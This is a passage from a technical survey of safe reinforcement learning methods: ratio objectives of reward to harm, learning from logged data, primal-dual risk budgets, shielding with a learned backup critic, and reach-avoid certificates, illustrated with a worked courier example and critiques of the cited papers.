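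We can approximate the best ratio by bisecting on κ and running McMahan's 2024 scheme at each step with r − κd as the reward. If the scheme finds a policy with R − κD > 0, that policy fits the budget and has a ratio above κ. If it doesn't, no policy within the budget has R − κD above ε, so the best ratio is at most κ + ε/D₀. We can therefore get within about ε/D₀ of the best ratio in polynomial time, as long as the rewards, harm costs and values of κ are not too large and D₀ is not too small. The version for non-negative rewards doesn't apply, because r − κd is often negative. If some policies have almost no risk, ε must be tiny, and the running time grows with 1/ε³.

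## Learning from data instead of a known model

So far, the agent has known every reward, risk and transition probability in advance. Without this knowledge, it has to learn from its own experience or from a log of another agent's. It can estimate the whole model and plan with it, or estimate the values of actions directly, which is called model-free learning. With either approach, the ratio is hard to estimate when harm is rare, and an agent that learns by trial and error may cause harm before it knows which actions are dangerous.

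### Estimating a ratio when harm is rare

Suppose all of the courier's harm comes from accidents, each with a harm of 250. Fast-careful has an accident in 1% of episodes and careful-careful in 0.6%, so their expected risks are still 2.5 and 1.5. We know the expected rewards exactly and estimate each risk by its average over the recorded episodes. The true ratio of fast-careful is 2.4, and its estimates behave as follows:

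| Episodes | Expected accidents | Chance of no accident | Average estimated ratio, given at least one accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 37% | 1.84 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.004% | 2.71 |
| 10,000 | 100 | practically zero | 2.42 |

If a policy's record contains no accidents, its estimated ratio is infinite. After 100 episodes, this is the case 37% of the time for fast-careful and 55% of the time for careful-careful, which has the lower true ratio. The result of comparing their estimates therefore depends mostly on luck.

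The estimate is biased even when there are accidents, because underestimating the risk raises the ratio more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. With 1,000 episodes, five accidents instead of ten raise the estimated ratio from 2.4 to 4.8, while 15 accidents lower it only to 1.6. For small errors, the relative bias is about the square of the relative error in the risk, so a 10% error gives a bias of about 1%. The average for 100 episodes is too low only because it leaves out the infinite ratios.

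Estimating R − κD avoids the division. With κ = 2.4 and 100 episodes, the estimate is 6 if there was no accident, 0 if there was one and −6 if there were two. The estimate is very noisy, but its average is 0, the true value. Picking the policy with the highest estimate still favours lucky policies, but a record with no accidents no longer gets an infinite score. Most ratio-learning methods therefore learn the value of R − κD and adjust κ separately.

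### Adjusting κ in small steps

Q-learning is a standard model-free method. It stores a number Q(s, a) for each action in each state, and after every step moves that number a little towards the reward just received plus the best stored value in the next state. For a long-run ratio, the update can take the form

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r − κd − Q₀ + maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where α is a step size and Q₀ is the stored value of one fixed reference state and action. Subtracting Q₀ keeps the values from growing forever. For a fixed κ, Q₀ approaches the best long-run average of r − κd. As in bisection, its sign shows whether κ is too low or too high, so we can find the best ratio by slowly moving κ up or down.

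The first of two algorithms by Suttle and colleagues belongs to this family. It works on two timescales, updating κ slowly enough that the Q-values have time to settle for the current κ before it changes much. Suttle and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to the global optimum with probability one if it stores a separate value for each state and action. The theorem doesn't bound how long this takes.

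Xu, Guo and colleagues, in *No Regret Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Online Scheduling with Multi-Stage Tasks*, do give a rate. In their problem, tasks of random types arrive one after another, each task is a short MDP, and the aim is to maximise total reward divided by total cost. The courier is a simple case with two types of task and one step per task. Their algorithm, RM2VI, chooses the action with the highest estimated reward minus κ times cost, then updates κ after each task:

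κ ← κ + η(V − κW).

Here V and W are the current estimates of the task's total reward and total cost. The algorithm also keeps κ between a lower and an upper bound.

Suppose the courier already knows its rewards and risks, and η = 0.01. At κ = 2, it does job A fast, which raises κ by 0.01 × (10 − 6) = 0.04. It does job B carefully, which lowers κ by 0.02. Since the jobs are equally likely, κ rises by 0.01 per episode on average. At κ = 2.4, the two changes are +0.028 and −0.028, so they cancel on average. The courier doesn't need to estimate how often each job comes up, because each job changes κ in proportion to how often it arrives.

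Xu and colleagues prove that the gap between the learned ratio and the globally best one shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/4), where T is the total number of steps. Halving this bound takes 16 times as much data. The guarantee applies only once the number of tasks is large compared with the number of states, actions and task types.

The proof also assumes that every step adds at least some c_min > 0 to the denominator of the ratio. This is natural when the denominator measures computing time or energy, but when it measures harm, a safe action often adds nothing. Even if c_min is positive, part of the error bound is proportional to 1/c_min², so lowering the smallest harm from 1 to 0.1 makes that part 100 times larger. We could add a small constant harm to every step to satisfy the assumption, but that would change which policy has the best ratio.

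RM2VI explores through optimism. It overestimates the rewards of actions it has rarely tried and underestimates their costs, by an amount that shrinks with the square root of the number of tries. This makes the agent try every action that might be good. A bad trial may be acceptable when it only wastes money, but when the cost is injuries, a cautious designer would want the agent to overestimate the costs of rarely tried actions instead.

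Xu and colleagues tested the method on two simulated problems, running each ten times. In the first, a shop chooses discounts for 10,000 customers, with up to five offers per customer. In the second, a server chooses training lengths for 15,000 machine-learning jobs, with two decisions per job. In both problems, RM2VI reached a higher ratio than both algorithms by Suttle and colleagues and a version of Q-learning that used the ratio at each step as its reward. To compare fairly with these model-free methods, Xu and colleagues used a simplified version of RM2VI that learns from samples, so their theorem doesn't directly cover it.

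According to Xu and colleagues, the competing methods learned the best policy for each type of task separately. For the courier, that would be the careful-careful policy, with a ratio of 2.00 instead of 2.40. Part of RM2VI's lead may therefore come from how Xu and colleagues set up the comparison. Suttle and colleagues' methods maximise an overall long-run ratio, so adding the task type to the state could have narrowed the gap.

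### Dinkelbach iteration with approximate values

An agent can also keep κ fixed while it learns a policy, then reset κ to that policy's estimated ratio, rather than adjust κ after every task. This is Dinkelbach iteration with a learning algorithm in place of the exact solver. *Fractional Deep Reinforcement Learning for Age-Minimal Mobile Edge Computing* (Jin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) proves that the iteration can still work when each round solves its problem only approximately.

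The application is a phone or sensor that needs fresh results from computing tasks. The age of a result is the time since the device created the task behind it. The device decides where to run each task and how long to wait before creating the next one. The average age is the expected area under the age curve between two tasks divided by the expected time between them, so the device has to minimise a ratio.

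Waiting before starting the next task can lower the average age of the information. Suppose each task takes either no time or two seconds, with equal probability. A device that never waits has an average age of 2 seconds. If it waits 0.83 seconds after every instant result, the average falls to 1.83 seconds. Starting another task immediately after an instant result would gain little, because the information is already fresh.

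For each state and action, the algorithm learns the numerator N and the denominator D of the ratio, so that Q = N − κD. Once the largest error in Q is below a fraction α of the size of the best value at the starting state, the algorithm sets κ to N/D at that state. Under this condition, the error in κ eventually shrinks to about α times its previous size with each update.

For the courier with α = ½, the best value in the first round, at κ = 0, is 7.5, so the Q-values can be off by up to 3.75. In the second round, at κ = 1.67, the best value is 1.83 and the allowed error is only 0.92. The allowed error goes to zero as κ approaches the best ratio. Jin and colleagues argue that the number of learning steps per round still doesn't have to grow. But a learner can't check whether its error is small enough, because it doesn't know the true Q-values, and their practical version runs for a fixed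 number of steps per round.

That practical version uses neural networks, which the theorem doesn't cover. The experiments simulated 20 devices sharing two servers. The headline result is an average age up to 57.6% lower than with methods that ignore the fractional form, although the paper also reports a 73.6% reduction with faster servers. The main comparison method minimised the average of the individual tasks' ratios, which is a different objective, and it couldn't wait between tasks. In the experiment with the 73.6% reduction, waiting lowered the age by at most 19.9%, so the rest of the method still accounts for a reduction of at least 67%.

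With several learning devices, the best policy for one depends on how busy the others keep the servers. Jin, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous Fractional Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Age-Minimal Mobile Edge Computing*, model this as a game in which each device minimises its own ratio. They give conditions under which the method converges to a Nash equilibrium, where no device can improve by changing only its own policy. This local guarantee holds only if learning starts close enough to an equilibrium. An equilibrium isn't necessarily the best outcome for the devices as a group. In simulations, their algorithm reduced the average age by up to 42.0% compared with the best existing method.

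### Policy gradients for ratios

A policy gradient method adjusts the parameters of a policy in the direction that improves the objective fastest. For a ratio, the quotient rule gives

∇(R/D) = (∇R − κ∇D)/D, where κ is the current ratio R/D.

Since D is positive, this is the direction that most improves R − κD with κ held fixed. An ordinary gradient method can therefore use r − κd as its reward, as long as it keeps updating its estimate of κ.

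Suppose the courier does each job fast half the time. Then R = 5.25, D = 3 and κ = 1.75. Raising the probability of doing job A fast changes the ratio at a rate of (3 − 1.75 × 1)/3 ≈ 0.42, and for job B the rate is (1.5 − 1.75 × 2)/3 ≈ −0.67. Following the gradient therefore moves the courier towards the best policy, which is to do job A fast and job B carefully.

The second algorithm by Suttle and colleagues is an actor-critic method. It combines a policy (the actor) with a learned value estimate (the critic), which is used to identify actions that turned out better than expected. They prove that the algorithm converges with probability one when the critic's estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features, but they claim global optimality only for the Q-learning algorithm. As a function of the occupancy measure, the ratio has no local maxima that are not global. However, a policy with few parameters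 may be unable to move directly towards a better one, so gradient ascent can stop before reaching the best policy.

The Sharpe ratio is harder to learn because its gradient contains the variance. For a mean μ and variance V, it is

[∇μ − (μ/2V)∇V]/√V, with ∇V = ∇E[W²] − 2μ∇μ, where W is the reward.

Estimating μ∇μ causes a problem similar to estimating μ². Fast-careful earns 10 or 2 with equal probability, so μ² = 36, but the average of W² over single episodes is 52. Two estimates from the same episode have correlated errors, so their product is biased. We need either two independent episodes or a slowly updated estimate of the mean. Tamar and colleagues' policy-gradient method still guarantees only a local optimum.

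The Omega ratio is easier if it applies to the rewards of single steps. For a fixed target t, it can be written as the average of r − t divided by the average of the shortfall (t − r)₊, which is zero if the reward reaches the target. (Some definitions put the average excess in the numerator, which only adds 1 to the ratio.) Both are ordinary long-run averages, so any of the ratio-learning methods above can be used with the shortfall in place of the harm cost. With a target of 6, fast-fast has an average reward 1.5 above the target and an average shortfall of 0.5, so its ratio is 3. An Omega ratio for the total reward of a run would again need the running total in the state.

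### The frontier search on recorded data

Zadorojniy and colleagues also adapted their frontier search to learn from a log of past states, actions, rewards and risks. The data-driven version changes the exact algorithm in three ways:

1. It groups similar states and actions, averages their rewards and risks, and estimates transition probabilities by counting. It considers only actions that the log contains for that state.
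2. It starts with the action that has the lowest immediate risk in each state, although this policy may not have the lowest total risk.
3. It estimates R and D for each neighbouring policy from the log, which is called off-policy evaluation because another policy produced the data.

The search can't find an action that the log doesn't contain. If the log recorded the courier doing job A only carefully, the best ratio the search could find would be 2.00. The search can evaluate all neighbours in parallel because their estimates don't depend on one another.

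They ran 150 tests on a 5 × 5 grid with three obstacles, placed at random in each test. An agent has to travel from the top left cell to a goal, and each move has a 10% chance of sending it to a random cell. To create the data, they computed the optimal policy, added random actions at one of three noise levels and recorded 31,250 moves. The table gives the averages with 95% confidence intervals:

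| Noise level | Learned ratio ÷ optimal ratio | Search steps ÷ steps to the exact optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.64 ± 0.30 | 1.38 ± 0.26 |
| 30% | 2.64 ± 0.36 | 1.77 ± 0.19 |
| 100% | 2.63 ± 0.42 | 2.37 ± 0.25 |

In this experiment, which has negative rewards and risk scores, a lower ratio is better. If the goal were to maximise the ratio, no policy could truly score above the optimum, yet the learned ratio is 2.64 times the optimum. On this reading, the learned policies have 2.64 times as much travel penalty per unit of safety as the best policy.

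Zadorojniy and colleagues accurately describe the solution quality as "stable" under noise, but they don't discuss how far it is from the optimum. The gap is about the same whether the data come from a nearly optimal policy or a completely random one, so noise in the data is probably not the main cause. One possible cause is the final step of the printed algorithm, which returns the policy with the highest ratio. That is correct when reward and risk are positive, but in the grid experiment it would return the worst policy along the path. They also don't say whether the learned ratio is the policy's true ratio or the estimate from the log, so estimation error could contribute too.

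The number of steps does grow with noise, which Zadorojniy and colleagues attribute to the search starting further from the policy with the least risk. They also report that the exact method used for comparison failed in 4.7% of random grids because of numerical problems. They kept the grid small because on a larger one the agent would rarely touch the risky edges, and the problem would come close to an ordinary MDP.

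### Learning the price of a risk budget

With a risk budget, the agent has to learn the price λ instead of the ratio κ. Primal-dual learning adjusts λ after each block of steps, as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues do, but the agent is still learning the policy for the reward r − λd at the same time. The update is

λ ← max(0, λ + η(D − b)),

where D is the harm observed recently.

This often makes the harm oscillate around the budget, because the policy takes time to adapt when λ changes. Suppose the courier has a budget of 3 and updates λ after each block of episodes with η = 0.1. The best policy changes from fast-fast to fast-careful when λ rises above 0.75, but the courier takes ten blocks to switch. By then, λ has overshot to 2.25. It then falls to 0.25 before the courier switches back. Each cycle has about 13 blocks of fast-fast, with a harm of 4.5, and 40 blocks of fast-careful, with a harm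 of 2.5. The average harm is 3, which meets the budget, but the courier exceeds it by half for about 13 blocks in a row.

A smaller step size doesn't solve this. With η = 0.01, λ stays between 0.70 and 0.90, but the courier still runs fast-fast for 13 blocks at a time because the delay is the same. Starting from λ = 0, it also takes 60 blocks instead of 15 to first switch to fast-careful. A policy that changes gradually as λ changes would oscillate less.

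Ratio learning is less sensitive to such errors, because the courier still chooses fast-careful even if its estimate of κ is far from 2.4. With a budget of 3, however, the correct Lagrange multiplier on risk is exactly 0.75, the value at which the best policy switches, so even the smallest error affects which policy the courier chooses.

Singh, Gupta and Shroff (2020), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*, score an agent separately on reward and harm while it learns. Reward regret is how much less the agent has earned than the best policy within the limits would have. Cost regret is how far its total harm exceeds the budget for the same period. If the courier earns 6,200 and causes 3,050 in harm over 1,000 episodes, its reward regret is 175 and its cost regret is 50.

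These algorithms learn in a single run that never restarts, and they can handle several limits on average cost. A designer can tune them to reduce the regret for one kind of harm while increasing the other regrets, which is useful if injuries matter more than scratched paint. However, a low cost regret at the end doesn't rule out a period of high harm earlier.

### Shielding with a learned estimate of risk

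A shield checks the agent's choice before it acts and changes it if it is too risky. Most shields need a model of the environment. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, replace the model with a backup critic, a learned estimate of the lowest expected harm that can follow each action. Their method, ProSh, aims to keep expected harm within the budget during training as well as afterwards. It works as follows:

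1. The state includes the remaining budget for expected harm.
2. The agent proposes a probability and a budget for each action.
3. If an action's budget is less than its lowest expected harm, the shield raises it to that level.
4. If the average of these budgets exceeds the remaining budget, the shield mixes in the safest action until it fits.
5. After the action, the next state receives its own lowest expected harm plus whatever the chosen action's budget left over.

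Because the limit is on expected harm, a policy may still take a risky action with some probability. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give an example with a budget of 0.5 in which the best policy chooses between two actions with equal probability. A traditional shield would block the riskier action completely, as would a method that requires every run to stay within the budget.

The courier example shows how the shield works and how it can reduce the reward. With a budget of 3, the lowest possible expected harm before the coin flip is 1.5, which leaves 1.5. Step 5 adds this amount to the minimum for either job, giving a budget of 2.5 in job A and 3.5 in job B. The courier can then do job A fast at most 75% of the time and job B fast at most 37.5% of the time. At these limits, its expected harm is 3 and its reward is 5.81, compared with 6.375 for the best policy within the budget. Even fast-careful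 has a reward of 6, but the shield rules it out because it needs a budget of 3 in job A.

The loss occurs because the agent can't choose how to divide the leftover budget between the two results of the coin flip. McMahan's methods allow this choice, but they need a known model. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that ProSh can still reach the best policy if the environment is deterministic, because each action then has only one possible next state and the budget doesn't have to be divided.

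ProSh's safety guarantee is a proven upper bound on expected harm during training that depends only on how accurate the backup critic is. Suppose the critic estimates the harm of doing job B fast as 4 instead of 6. The shield would then allow it 75% of the time, and the courier's true expected harm would be 3.75, a quarter above its budget. Such underestimates are most likely when harm is rare, because the critic may not have seen any accidents yet. In experiments, ProSh exceeded the cost limit much less than other methods, even early in training. But an agent that knows nothing about its environment can't be sure that its first actions are safe.

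### Reaching a goal with a required probability

Some tasks combine a goal with a safety limit. For example, a warehouse vehicle may need to have at least probability p of reaching a loading dock without hitting anyone, while using as little battery power as possible. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this a minimum-cost reach-avoid problem in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*. In states where no policy can achieve p, the agent should maximize its probability of success.

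Their method learns a certificate, a number that is never higher than the true probability of success under the current policy. It comes from the equation

V(s) = max{ h(s), min{ g(s), γE[V(s′)] } }.

g is −M at the goal and positive everywhere else, and h is M in unsafe states and −M everywhere else. V is therefore −M at the goal and M in unsafe states. In other states, it is mostly the discounted average of the values of the states that follow. Pan and colleagues prove that if V(s) is negative, the probability of success from s is at least −V(s)/M. The positive values of g can vary between states, which gives the agent some feedback before it has ever reached the goal.

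The bound can be much too conservative. Suppose the vehicle is one step from the dock, with a 90% chance of reaching it and a 10% chance of a collision. With γ = 0.99, the certificate is 0.99 × (0.9 − 0.1) ≈ 0.79, because a collision counts as −1 instead of 0. Discounting lowers the certificate further on long trips. If the vehicle always arrives safely after 100 steps, the certificate is only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

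Pan and colleagues correct for long trips with a compensation factor, the average of γᵀ over successful runs, where T is the number of steps to the goal. In the 100-step example, dividing 0.37 by this factor gives the true probability of 1. But the factor depends on the current policy and has to be estimated. If the estimate is too low, the corrected certificate can exceed the true probability, and the guarantee no longer holds.

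Their algorithm uses this idea to train a policy on a substitute for the original objective. They prove that the algorithm converges with probability one, but only to a local optimum of the substitute. In simulated robot tasks, the algorithm had lower costs than earlier methods and met the reach-avoid requirement more consistently. As with ProSh, the strongest guarantee applies to an exactly computed quantity, but the agent has to act on a learned approximation.
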